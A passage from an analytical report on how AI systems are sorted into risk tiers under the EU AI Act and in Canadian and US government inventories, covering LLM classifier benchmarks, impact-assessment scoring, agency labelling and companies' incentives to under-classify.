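Another way to get labels is to choose the tier first and then describe a system that fits it. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) did this with the language model gpt-oss-120b. They drew up flowcharts of the Act's rules by hand, turned them into a prompt for each tier, and had the model write 339 scenarios: 70 prohibited, 86 high-risk, 84 limited-risk and 99 minimal-risk.

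They then used the benchmark to test a retrieval system, which looks up relevant articles of the Act and passes them to a language model. They used Mistral Small 3.2, which is small enough to run on a single powerful computer, and required it to answer with one word. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

| Tier | Scenarios recognised (recall) | Precision | F1 |
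| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | 62 of 70 (89%) | 86% | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 76 of 86 (88%) | 82% | 0.85 |
| Limited | 74 of 84 (88%) | 51% | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 29 of 99 (29%) | 97% | 0.45 |

The system classified about 71 per cent of the scenarios correctly. It misclassified most of the minimal-risk scenarios, and it classified about 145 scenarios as "limited" risk, although only 84 had that label. Davvetas and colleagues explain that the Act describes the upper tiers explicitly, while the lower tiers mostly cover whatever remains.

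Some of these errors may come from the labels. Davvetas and colleagues define limited risk by Article 50, on transparency, and Article 10, on the quality of training data, but Article 10 applies to high-risk systems. Elsewhere they describe limited-risk systems as operating in or near critical domains without posing significant harm, which isn't the Act's test either. A model that applied Article 50 correctly would lose points under these definitions.

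The good scores for the upper tiers are also less impressive than they look. For the prohibited tier, the prompt specified scenarios that explicitly violate Article 5 and qualify for none of the exceptions. One resulting scenario describes a shop's hidden audio system that nudges customers to buy high-margin goods "without their conscious awareness". This nearly repeats the wording of the ban, so a classifier can recognise the violation mostly by matching words. A real company would be more likely to advertise "in-store sound design that lifts sales".

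The benchmark accidentally includes some ambiguous scenarios. For example, it labels a system that manipulates social media posts to influence how people vote as "high-risk", but Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that the system could be prohibited. The benchmark lacks borderline cases that lawyers have deliberately chosen and labelled, such as a gas appliance whose energy-saving software might cause a fire. Davvetas and colleagues say that lawyers still have to validate the labels.

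They present the test as a demonstration of the benchmark and suggest that a larger model would do better. The score of 0.45 for minimal-risk systems therefore measures how one small model did with a simple prompt, not what language models can do in late 2026.

### Separating the facts from the rules

A language model that reads a description of an AI system and names a risk tier has to work out what the system does and apply the law to it at the same time. If the tier is wrong, it can be hard to tell which task failed. Several research groups have built tools that separate the two tasks.

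Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2023), in *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be*, worked from the proposed Act and reduced the conditions in Annex III to combinations of five concepts. Herdel and colleagues, who borrowed them for their prompts, list the definitions. For the CV ranker from Lyon, the answers would be:

| Concept | Meaning | CV ranker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain | The sector in which people will use the system | Employment |
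| Purpose | What the user wants to achieve with it | Shortlisting job applicants |
| Capability | What the technology does to serve the purpose | Scoring and ranking CVs |
| AI user | Who deploys and manages the system | The employer |
| AI subject | Who feels its effects | The applicants |

The ADAPT Centre (2023), the Irish research centre behind the work, describes an open vocabulary for the concepts. Such a vocabulary, or ontology, can record how terms are related, for instance that shortlisting applicants is a form of recruitment. A rule engine can then match the five answers to the entries in Annex III without a language model.

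People still have to make the hard decisions when they write the vocabulary and choose terms from it. Someone must decide in advance whether matching freelancers with clients is a form of recruitment, and a user must recognise the right term for an unusual product. The five concepts also cover only part of the Act. They omit whether a fault would endanger anyone, which matters for safety components. ADAPT Centre's *Is My AI System High-Risk?*, a checklist that grew out of the work, covers only Annex III, and users must first rule out the prohibited practices themselves. Golpayegani's later thesis, *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, deals with the Act as adopted.

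#### A model for the facts, a script for the tier

TERE4AI, an open-source tool, uses a language model to read ordinary documentation, which a vocabulary handles badly. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* reports the developers' November 2026 test of the tool on the two open-source systems that five experts in AI ethics also assessed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads a project's documentation, though not its code, and proposes values for up to 44 facts, such as the domain, the degree of autonomy and whether the system does anything that Article 5 bans. Each proposal must include a quotation, and the software discards the proposal if the quotation doesn't appear in the files. This check prevents the model from inventing evidence, but the model can still misread what it quotes.

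A person can then keep, change, reject or add facts. Finally, a script that uses no language model derives the tier from the confirmed facts. It reports which rule determined the tier and which facts are still unknown.

The script rated both systems high-risk even though 38 of the 44 facts were unknown for the hiring tool and 39 were unknown for a medical imaging tool. It could do so because one listed use is enough to make a system high-risk. To conclude that a system has no tier-specific duties, however, an assessor has to rule out every prohibited practice, every listed use and every transparency trigger, and six known facts aren't enough for that. A system that looks high-risk could also turn out to be prohibited once somebody fills in a missing fact.

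Reporting unknown facts is therefore useful, provided the user sees them. A company can use TERE4AI's list to see what it needs to find out next. An LLM classifier that labels a system "low-risk" from the same sparse documentation may not show how much it has assumed.

The design also helps separate disputes about the facts from disputes about how a rule applies to them. The experts had agreed on the hiring tool's tier but not on the imaging tool's. The imaging tool outlines organs in medical scans and also predicts body statistics from them, which the script had treated as biometric categorisation, a listed use. The majority found all 15 proposed facts correct, so the dispute was mainly over whether the rule fits them, and a lawyer could go straight to that question. The separation wasn't complete, since two experts found the documentation too thin to support the rule.

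The test had several limitations. The experts were not lawyers. The developers confirmed all the facts as proposed, so the test did not show whether human correction improves the tier assignment. They had also picked projects whose documentation states the facts that decide the tier. Only ten of the 128 public projects they considered met this condition and four others. On a typical project, the model might not find even the few facts it found here.

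### How closely legally trained people agree

A model can't be expected to match a lawyer more closely than other lawyers do. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) roughly measure this limit in *AIReg-Bench*, although for a different task. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented systems, such as exam proctoring and credit scoring software. All the systems were high-risk by design, and the task was to judge how likely each one was to comply with a particular article of the Act, such as the one on human oversight.

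Six people with legal training (lawyers, law graduates and law students) scored the excerpts from 1 to 5, and each excerpt received three scores. Their alpha was 0.651, just below the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two people, one much stricter than the rest and the other more lenient. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786. On one credit scoring system, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5. The participants could mark excerpts as difficult but rarely did, so these marks were a poor predictor of disagreement.

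Assigning a tier to a CV ranker should be easier than judging compliance, which is a matter of degree. But the three Kaiserslautern raters, who assigned tiers under the draft Act using short descriptions, reached an alpha of only about 0.5 before discussion. Neither figure is a fixed limit, but both suggest that many disagreements between a classifier and one person's labels won't be the classifier's errors.

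Marino and colleagues also gave the excerpts to ten language models, most of them from 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored within one point of the median human score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The median of three scores is easier to match than any single person's score because it leaves out the strictest and most lenient scores, so this result doesn't show that the model was more consistent than the lawyers.

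The models differed in leniency. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a higher score than the human median on 54 per cent of the excerpts and a lower one on only 2 per cent, while GPT-5 showed almost no bias. Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" made it less lenient but worsened its agreement with the lawyers on every other measure. Two honest companies could therefore get systematically different answers because they chose different models, and an instruction to be strict may not correct the difference. The models tested are no longer current.

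### Newer models on questions about the Act

The most recent comparison of models tests whether they know the rules, rather than having them assign tiers to a set of systems. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a contest that the German company regenold ran between May and August 2026. It had 110 open questions about the Act, written or edited by experts, each with a checklist of points that a correct answer must contain. Five specialised assistants took part, along with three general-purpose systems for comparison.

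In the harder round, each question followed a made-up conversation of several turns. After the system answered, a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations, and only the system's second answer counted. The table shows the share of questions on which each system met every checklist point.

| System | Plain question | After an objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ansvar AI (specialised) | 90.3% | 87.0% |
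| GPT-5.5 with excerpts from the Act | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Pharos Labs (specialised) | 89.1% | 86.4% |
| Antifragile AI (specialised) | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Unnamed company (specialised) | 80.6% | 85.2% |
| Unnamed search-based model, early 2025 | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| Unnamed university laboratory (specialised) | 62.7% | 61.8% |

On plain questions, GPT-5.5, released in the second quarter of 2026, scored about 18 percentage points higher than the general model from early 2025. The two models differ in design as well as age, but the gap is a good reason not to judge today's classifiers by tests of older models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6. The specialised assistants had no clear advantage in correctness. Ansvar AI beat GPT-5.5 by about one question in 110. Ansvar AI and Pharos Labs both ranked above GPT-5.5 overall, more because of their shorter answers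 and more precise references to the Act than because of correctness.

#### Wrong answers that may be right

The tested systems failed most often on questions about classification. One question was whether an AI system is high-risk if it structures information or removes duplicates from it for a use listed in Annex III. Another was about systems that detect patterns in decision-making for such a use. The checklist required a clear "no", but the tested systems repeatedly answered "not necessarily". They failed 45 of 48 judgements on the duplicates question and 43 of 48 on the decision-pattern question.

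"Not necessarily" is arguably the better answer. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do such limited tasks, but never those that profile people, and neither question rules out profiling. The made-up conversation in the contest's harder round includes this rule. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the failures may partly reflect the question writer's preference. If both answers had counted as correct, a system that failed only on the wording would have gained 1.8 percentage points.

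The systems also lost marks for caution on a question about the duties of a company that uses a powerful language model to check whether customers have confirmed payments by email. The checklist required a firm statement that this use is not high-risk. GPT-5.5 answered that it normally would not be, unless it fell within a high-risk category. The objection to hedging is stronger here because the question includes enough facts to decide.

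A classification tool should ask whether the duplicate-removal system profiles people before assigning it a tier, but it should classify the payment-email system without asking for more information. A test that credits only firm answers will favour tools that guess when they should ask.

Systems also often failed the question of what the Act's risk categories are. They lost marks if they mentioned "limited risk" without explaining that the Act doesn't define such a category. The models' training data presumably includes a lot of text that repeats the four-level pyramid, and a classifier that returns exactly one of its levels will reproduce that simplification.

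GPT-5.4 marked the answers. A human reviewer checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with all of them, so marking errors are unlikely to explain the results. The questions cover the Act as it stood before the July 2026 amendment, so a model could do well on them and still apply the old definition of a safety component.

### Repeated runs and reworded descriptions

A decision tree gives the same tier every time for the same answers, but a language model may not. No published test appears to have measured how often a tier classifier changes its answer when it is given the same description many times, or the same facts in different words. Accuracy figures don't show how often this happens. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 per cent of systems when it decides whether they are high-risk. Two runs will never disagree if it always makes the same mistakes, but they will disagree on 18 per cent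 of systems if its mistakes fall at random in each run. A company could then get a different answer by running the classifier again.

Existing studies offer only hints about whether automated classifiers give consistent results across repeated runs. Virgolin and colleagues ran the marking model three times on each answer, and the overall scores varied by less than 1 per cent. But checking an answer against a short list of points is easier than choosing a tier, and they ran the competing systems only once per round. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* acknowledges that its evaluation did not include repeated runs either.

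The contest came closer to testing stability by having a simulated user object to the systems' answers. GPT-5.5 with web search scored a little over four percentage points lower after the objection, a net loss of about five correct answers, while the score of GPT-5.5 with excerpts from the Act hardly changed. These are net figures, however, so a system that corrected ten answers and spoiled ten others would have the same score as one that changed none.

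Davvetas and colleagues remark that the choice of keywords can decide whether a system is rated limited or minimal risk, but they did not measure this. Two employees who describe the same product honestly may well use different words, such as "ranks applicants" and "sorts applications by fit". If that difference changes the tier, the tool is unreliable even when nobody is choosing words to get a low rating.

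Such a test would need few resources. A researcher could take 100 product descriptions, have someone write four paraphrases of each that keep every fact, and run the originals and paraphrases through the classifier ten times each. This would produce 5,000 classifications, fewer than half of the roughly 12,000 that the appliedAI Institute for Europe obtained from its five models. If the tier never changed for any product, the true share of unstable products would very probably be below 3 per cent. Lawyers would not have to label anything, because the test only compares the classifier's answers with one another. The institute has published its code, and its five models have already classified each product, so a researcher could start by counting how often their answers differed.

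## Impact-assessment forms and self-rated inventories in government

Officials usually give a government AI system one rating, which they often have to publish, whereas a language model can classify the same system ten times in a few minutes. Canada and the United States both have public records of officials' ratings. Canadian departments use a scored form, while US agencies apply a short definition and a list of examples.

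### How Canada's form turns answers into a level

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The requirement covers any tool or statistical model that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines such a decision as one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A program that only recommends who should get a benefit is therefore covered, even if an official makes the final decision.

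The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, last updated in May 2026, describes 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce the risk. The last column below gives scores for an invented program that helps officials decide disability grant applications.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
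| Project (reasons for automating, people served) | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System (capabilities, who built it) | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm (whether it can explain its outputs) | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision (what kind it is) | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact (rights, health, money, reversibility) | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data (personal information, sources, security) | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **95** |
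| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Data quality, fair procedure and privacy measures | 37 | 67 | 53 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **61** |

If the mitigation score reaches 80 per cent of the maximum possible, the software deducts 15 per cent from the raw impact score. Otherwise, it leaves the raw score unchanged. It then converts the result to a percentage of the maximum impact score and assigns a level.

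| Level | Percentage | Impact | Peer review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25 | Little or none | None |
| II | 26–50 | Moderate | At least one expert |
| III | 51–75 | High | At least one expert |
| IV | 76–100 | Very high | Stricter |

The grants program scores 95 of 169 points, or 56 per cent, which puts it at Level III. Its mitigation score is 61 out of 77, or 79 per cent, just too low for the deduction. If the team changes one answer, perhaps about the audit trail, and gains one point, the mitigation score rises to 80.5 per cent, the impact score falls from 95 to 80.75, and the program drops to Level II at 48 per cent. A program with 110 raw points would stay at Level III even with the deduction, so the deduction changes the level only for systems in the lower part of a band.

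Besides peer review, the duties that can depend on the impact level include human involvement in decisions, staff training, contingency plans and approval by the department's most senior official or the Treasury Board, according to *Government of Canada’s Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a guide by the law firm Osler.

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, peer reviewers can be academics, civil society researchers, officials from another government body or outside vendors. A reviewer might well notice a wrong answer on the form. But a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I doesn't need a reviewer, so the most under-classified systems lack this safeguard.

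#### Unknown answers and the weight of each area

Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on the risk questions it can understate the risk. For example, a team that doesn't know where some of a system's data came from might give the system 84 points, or 49.7 per cent, which puts it at Level II. A second team that knows the source and adds three points for it would reach 51.5 per cent and Level III, which has heavier duties, even though both teams followed the instructions honestly.

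The scoring also allows a low total in one area to offset a high one in another. The decision and impact areas are together worth 60 points, or 36 per cent of the maximum, so a system with the worst possible answers in both and no points elsewhere would be rated Level II. That combination is unlikely, because a system that can seriously harm people will usually also use personal data and serve vulnerable groups.

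#### What the published assessments contain

Departments publish their final results on a government website. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system for managing the workload of Employment Insurance claims. The system has a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I, so the department needed no peer review and didn't have to notify claimants. Based on the current maximum score, the system would need about 14 more points to reach Level II. Outsiders can read and question the department's answers, but they would need to know the system to tell whether 30 is the right score.

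Comparing assessments from different years can mislead because the form keeps changing. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* had about 57 questions. A later version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the scoring also changed and that the responsible officials call the form a work in progress. Two similar systems may therefore have different levels only because they were assessed with different versions.

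In the government's own review, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies list further challenges: the directive's scope, periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication. The 2024 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* addresses two of these by requiring departments to publish the assessment before a system goes into production and to update it on a schedule. Scope is harder to check from outside. If a department decides that the directive doesn't cover a system, it completes no form, and readers of the published assessments can't tell that a system was left out.

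### How US agencies decide what is high-impact

US federal agencies have a single upper tier, "high-impact", and no common scoring form. The rules come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and appeals, and invite feedback. They had to stop using any system that did not meet these requirements, although the memorandum allows waivers and exempts small, short pilots.

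Vought lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include safety-critical functions of infrastructure, patient diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects, eligibility for federal benefits and screening of job applicants. An agency can rebut the presumption without outside approval. An official sends written reasons to the agency's own chief AI officer, who must show them to OMB on request, and the agency must publish a summary.

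The presumption is weaker than it looks because it applies only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, and whether a system meets that test is most of what the agency has to decide anyway. An official who thinks a diagnostic tool merely informs doctors could conclude that the presumption doesn't apply to it.

"Principal basis" is also hard to apply. Suppose an agency used the Lyon company's CV ranker on 500 applicants, and a recruiter read the top 20 CVs. The recruiter's reading probably mattered most for the person who got the job, but the ranking was the whole basis for rejecting the 480 people whose CVs nobody read. Two officials could reach opposite answers by thinking of different applicants. The memorandum says that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but doesn't specify how much the human has to contribute before the AI stops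 being a principal basis.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, makes a similar criticism in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article from the government technology news site FedScoop. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. She is probably right that officials would then agree more often, but they would also put many more systems in the upper tier, including some that hardly affect the outcome.

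### The 2025 inventory

Agencies publish lists of their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) determines the tier with one multiple-choice question, "Is the AI use case high-impact?" Agencies must fill in nine more fields about testing, appeals and other safeguards only if the answer is yes and the system is fully deployed.

The US federal government's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that agencies rated 445 of them, or 12.3 per cent, high-impact. Agencies placed another 110 in a category for uses they had presumed high-impact but then decided were not, about one for every four that kept the label. The Brookings study also found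 that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. Those 215 are nearly three fifths of the department's own list. NASA rated one of its 425 uses high-impact, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which has the longest list of any agency, rated only a very small share that way. Part of this gap arises because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while NASA told FedScoop that most of its uses are in research. The health department's low figure is more surprising, but the totals don't show whether its officials are lenient or its systems mostly do office work.

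Brookings also compared the 2025 labels with those of 2024, when the upper tier covered "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. It could match just over 1,000 uses by agency and name.

| 2024 label | 2025: high-impact | 2025: not high-impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rights- or safety-impacting | 175 | 32 |
| Neither | 8 | About 800 |

If we treat 2024 and 2025 as two raters, the labels agree for about 96 per cent of the matched uses, and Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.87, comfortably above the usual standard. But this only measures stability. The same agency rated each use both times, often with the previous year's answer at hand, so it could easily have repeated a 2024 mistake in 2025.

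Four times as many AI uses left the upper tier as entered it. Of the 32 that left, nine were law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Brookings describes the earlier test as broader, covering AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. However, *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026) finds that the earlier definition of rights-impacting AI also included "principal basis", so the new wording may not account for every downgrade.

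### Similar tools with different labels

Agencies use different procedures to apply the definition. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* describes a checklist at the Department of Energy, an impact-assessment form at the Department of Labor and an expert committee at the Department of Transportation. Langevin accepts that a hospital system and a parole system need different questions about risk. She objects to leaving each agency to design its own process, because the quality will then depend on the agency's staff and budget. The small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, for example, was still developing its procedure.

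Agencies can read the same memorandum very differently, as their treatment of hiring software shows. Immigration and Customs Enforcement labelled an AI tool for screening CVs high-impact before retiring it in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports. OPM's own guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, repeats that pre-employment screening is presumed high-impact, but it also tells agencies not to treat the analysis as "a barrier to adoption". The two tools may differ in how much weight recruiters give them, which a reader would need to know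 but can't learn from a label.

Labels for face recognition vary too. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the FBI labels nine of its 50 AI uses high-impact, including face recognition. The Department of Homeland Security gives the same label to Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and check their identity. Yet in July 2026 the department removed the label from a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud, on the grounds that officers use it as an advanced search function. One could defend the distinction because an officer could check the search results before acting, though an officer could also check a match from Mobile Fortify.

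Office software can change tier without changing its function. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that, around the April deadline, the Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact. This was plausibly a correction, because OMB's reporting guidance lets agencies list common uses of such assistants, including drafting documents and writing code, collectively unless a particular use is high-impact.

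Other changes are harder to assess. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased its published answers about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although the department had reported it as operational since September 2025. Pilots can be exempt from the safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, complained to FedScoop that when the department decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". The July update contained one upgrade, for a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration.

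### What auditors found in the inventories

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the tax service's internal inventory of 126 active AI uses and found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of all entries omitted the expected benefit, and nearly a tenth didn't indicate whether the system was active or what stage it had reached. The tax service had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff.

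The auditors also found that the inventory omitted AI that helps criminal investigators gather online information and, until GAO pointed it out, AI that a contractor uses to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials said they hadn't realised that the contractor used AI. For the criminal investigation tools, they knew about the inventory but not that it covered contractors' software. An agency can't put a system in the right tier if nobody there knows it has to be listed. M-25-21 presumes several law-enforcement uses of AI to be high-impact.

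GAO and the IRS disagreed about whether to list three uses of one AI tool separately. The IRS had built the tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose taxpayers for risk-based audits. The IRS listed all three as one use because they had a similar goal. GAO wanted three entries, partly so that officials could judge separately whether each use was high-impact. GAO has the stronger case, because being selected for a research sample can have different consequences for a taxpayer than being selected as a suspected non-payer. Combining the uses would also make any count of high-impact uses too low if more than one qualified.

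The problems extend beyond the tax service. An earlier GAO audit found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small-business programmes, states that the Small Business Administration published no inventory until March 2026 and that its officials couldn't explain why. A month later, it was among the agencies that reported no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that by September the agency's inspector general was calling for better classification of such uses.

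### Adding a second assessor

The Canadian and US records contain no case in which two teams independently completed the same form for the same system. The closest thing to a second opinion is GAO's dispute with the tax service, which concerns how to divide up the entries rather than which tier they belong in. Canadian departments complete their form twice, at the start of the design phase and again before production, but the system may change in between, and the team giving the second set of answers already knows the first. Readers can therefore use published forms to find missing entries, blank fields and odd differences between agencies, but not to learn how often another assessor would have chosen the same tier.

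Canada could test whether reviewers and departments assign the same risk level by having peer reviewers answer the 65 risk questions from a system's documentation before they see the department's answers. This would cost little, but it would have to include a random sample of Level I systems, which otherwise get no reviewer. The results would show how often the two sets of answers lead to different levels and which questions cause the disagreement.

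In the United States, OMB could take the 110 uses that agencies exempted from the presumption, add 110 that kept the high-impact label, and remove the labels. Two officials from other agencies would then rate each use from the same file. If they agreed on 80 per cent of the 220, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Using equal numbers from each group would also keep alpha informative. A second pair of officials could answer Friedler's question about the same files, to test whether people find it easier to agree on whether AI is part of a decision than on whether it is the principal basis.

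## Misreporting and the incentive to land in a lower tier

A company that classifies its own AI product may save several hundred thousand euros by placing it in a lower tier. Its customers gain too, because neither providers nor deployers have to meet the high-risk duties for a system outside the high-risk tier. Two officials who rate another agency's AI from a file gain nothing from a low rating. None of the experiments gave assessors an incentive to choose a lower tier and then checked their answers, so the evidence consists mostly of cost calculations, the text of the rules and New York City's experience with a similar law.

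### When under-classifying pays

Consider a company that cares only about money and knows that its product is high-risk. Placing the product in a lower tier pays if:

compliance cost saved > chance of detection × penalty

The usual estimate of what a company saves by avoiding the high-risk tier is €216,000 to €319,000, for a 50-person company's first year with one high-risk product. This 2021 figure, cited by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, is dated because it priced the Commission's original proposal. It is also disputed, and much of the dispute concerns the quality management system, a company's written procedures for controlling how it designs and tests its products. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS, a think tank that co-wrote the original study, stresses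 that only companies without such a system would pay the full amount.

The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, had put the total at up to €400,000. CEPS rejected that figure and suspected that the centre had simply added €330,000 and €71,400. The €400,000 figure still circulates, for instance in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025). In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the centre's analyst Ben Mueller defends including the quality system in the total. Commission staff reply in the same piece that this would be misleading because most companies making AI already have one. Their argument fits an established manufacturer better than a young software firm that has never sold a regulated product.

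A company's incentive to land in a lower tier depends more on the cost it expects than on the cost it would actually pay. Whittaker, in *EU AI Act*, reports a survey of more than 100 AI startups in which about half expected to pay €160,000 to €330,000 and 19 per cent expected to pay more.

Under the amended rules on fines, reproduced in *Chapter XII*, a large provider that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Since July 2026 the lower limit has also applied to small mid-caps, which ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) defines as companies with fewer than 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover.

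Calculating the fine requires assuming a turnover. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) models an AI provider with 150 employees and revenues of €23.2 million. A 50-person company with the same revenue per employee would have revenues of about €7.7 million. The first row below rounds this up to €10 million, which makes the fine larger. All three rows use the 2021 cost estimate, although a bigger company would probably pay more.

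| Turnover | Highest fine | Break-even chance of detection, fine only | Break-even chance, fine plus late compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €10 million | €300,000 | 72% to over 100% | 42–52% |
| €100 million (small mid-cap) | €3 million | 7–11% | 7–10% |
| €1 billion | €30 million | 0.7–1.1% | 0.7–1.1% |

Under-classifying a system saves a company money on average whenever the chance of detection is below the break-even figure. For the smallest company, the highest possible fine is about equal to the cost of complying. At the upper cost estimate, the fine alone would not deter that company even if detection were certain.

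The last column is more realistic, because an authority that finds the error will also order the company to comply. The company then pays the fine, F, on top of the compliance cost, C, so the break-even chance is C ÷ (C + F). An authority would still have to catch about half of such companies to make cheating unprofitable. The 2026 amendment also weakened the deterrent for the small mid-cap, which previously risked a fine of €15 million and had a break-even chance of only 1 to 2 per cent.

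Actual fines may be well below the maximum, because authorities must consider factors such as whether the company acted intentionally, how far it cooperated and how much it gained. If they fined the smallest company half the maximum, its break-even chance would rise to between 59 and 68 per cent. The appliedAI Institute for Europe recommends that German authorities acknowledge good-faith efforts and use fines only as a last resort. That is fair to startups that make honest mistakes, but it also lowers the expected fine for companies that misreport deliberately and can pass it off as a mistake.

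The calculation leaves out lost customers, lawsuits and the honesty of many managers, all of which favour correct classification. Its most important number, the chance of detection, is also unknown because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

### Lying, favourable readings and redesign

The Lyon company could try to get its CV ranker into a lower tier in several ways, and a regulator should distinguish between them.

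It could lie, for example by stating that the program doesn't score applicants. An inspector who opened the program would see the scores.

It could instead admit the scoring and argue that a score only prepares the recruiter's decision. Every fact on the form would then be true, so an inspector who opened the program would learn nothing new. The dispute would be about the meaning of "preparatory".

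The company could also remove the scoring, so that the program only converts CVs to a common format and files them by job, and the recruiter has to read them all. Applicants would then no longer risk losing a job because of a low score, which is the sort of harm the high-risk rules are meant to prevent. The lower tier would be correct, and the incentive to reach it would have led the company to reduce the risk.

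Finally, the company could keep the ranking and add a button for the recruiter to "confirm" it. The form would then show a human decision, but the 480 applicants at the bottom would be no better off. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the button would not lower the tier, because human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. The Commission also judges AI agents that work together by their joint purpose. Terms of service that forbid high-risk uses can also be a change only on paper.

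The question "Does a human make the final decision?" can't distinguish the last two cases. A better question would be how many applicants the recruiter rejects without reading their CVs.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* gives a reason to expect that companies will interpret the rules in their favour and make changes on paper more often than they will lie. Compliance with the Act is expensive, which gives companies a reason to circumvent it, but the heavy fines give them a reason to obey the letter of the law. The paper calls the resulting behaviour "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. The prediction is plausible, though the heaviest fine the paper cites, €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, applies to prohibited practices and not to misclassified high-risk systems.

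LLM classifiers make favourable wording easier to find. A user can keep rewording the description of the same product until the tool returns a low tier, and keep only that result. If each honest rewording had an independent 10 per cent chance of lowering the tier, seven attempts would give the user about a 52 per cent chance of getting a lower tier at least once. No published test appears to have given users an incentive to try this. A tool that stored every description and result would at least let an auditor see the earlier attempts.

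### How the Article 6(3) exemption works

Article 6(3) lets a provider take an Annex III system out of the high-risk tier. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions, and the draft guidelines give examples for each.

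| Condition | Could qualify | Goes too far |
| --- | --- | --- |
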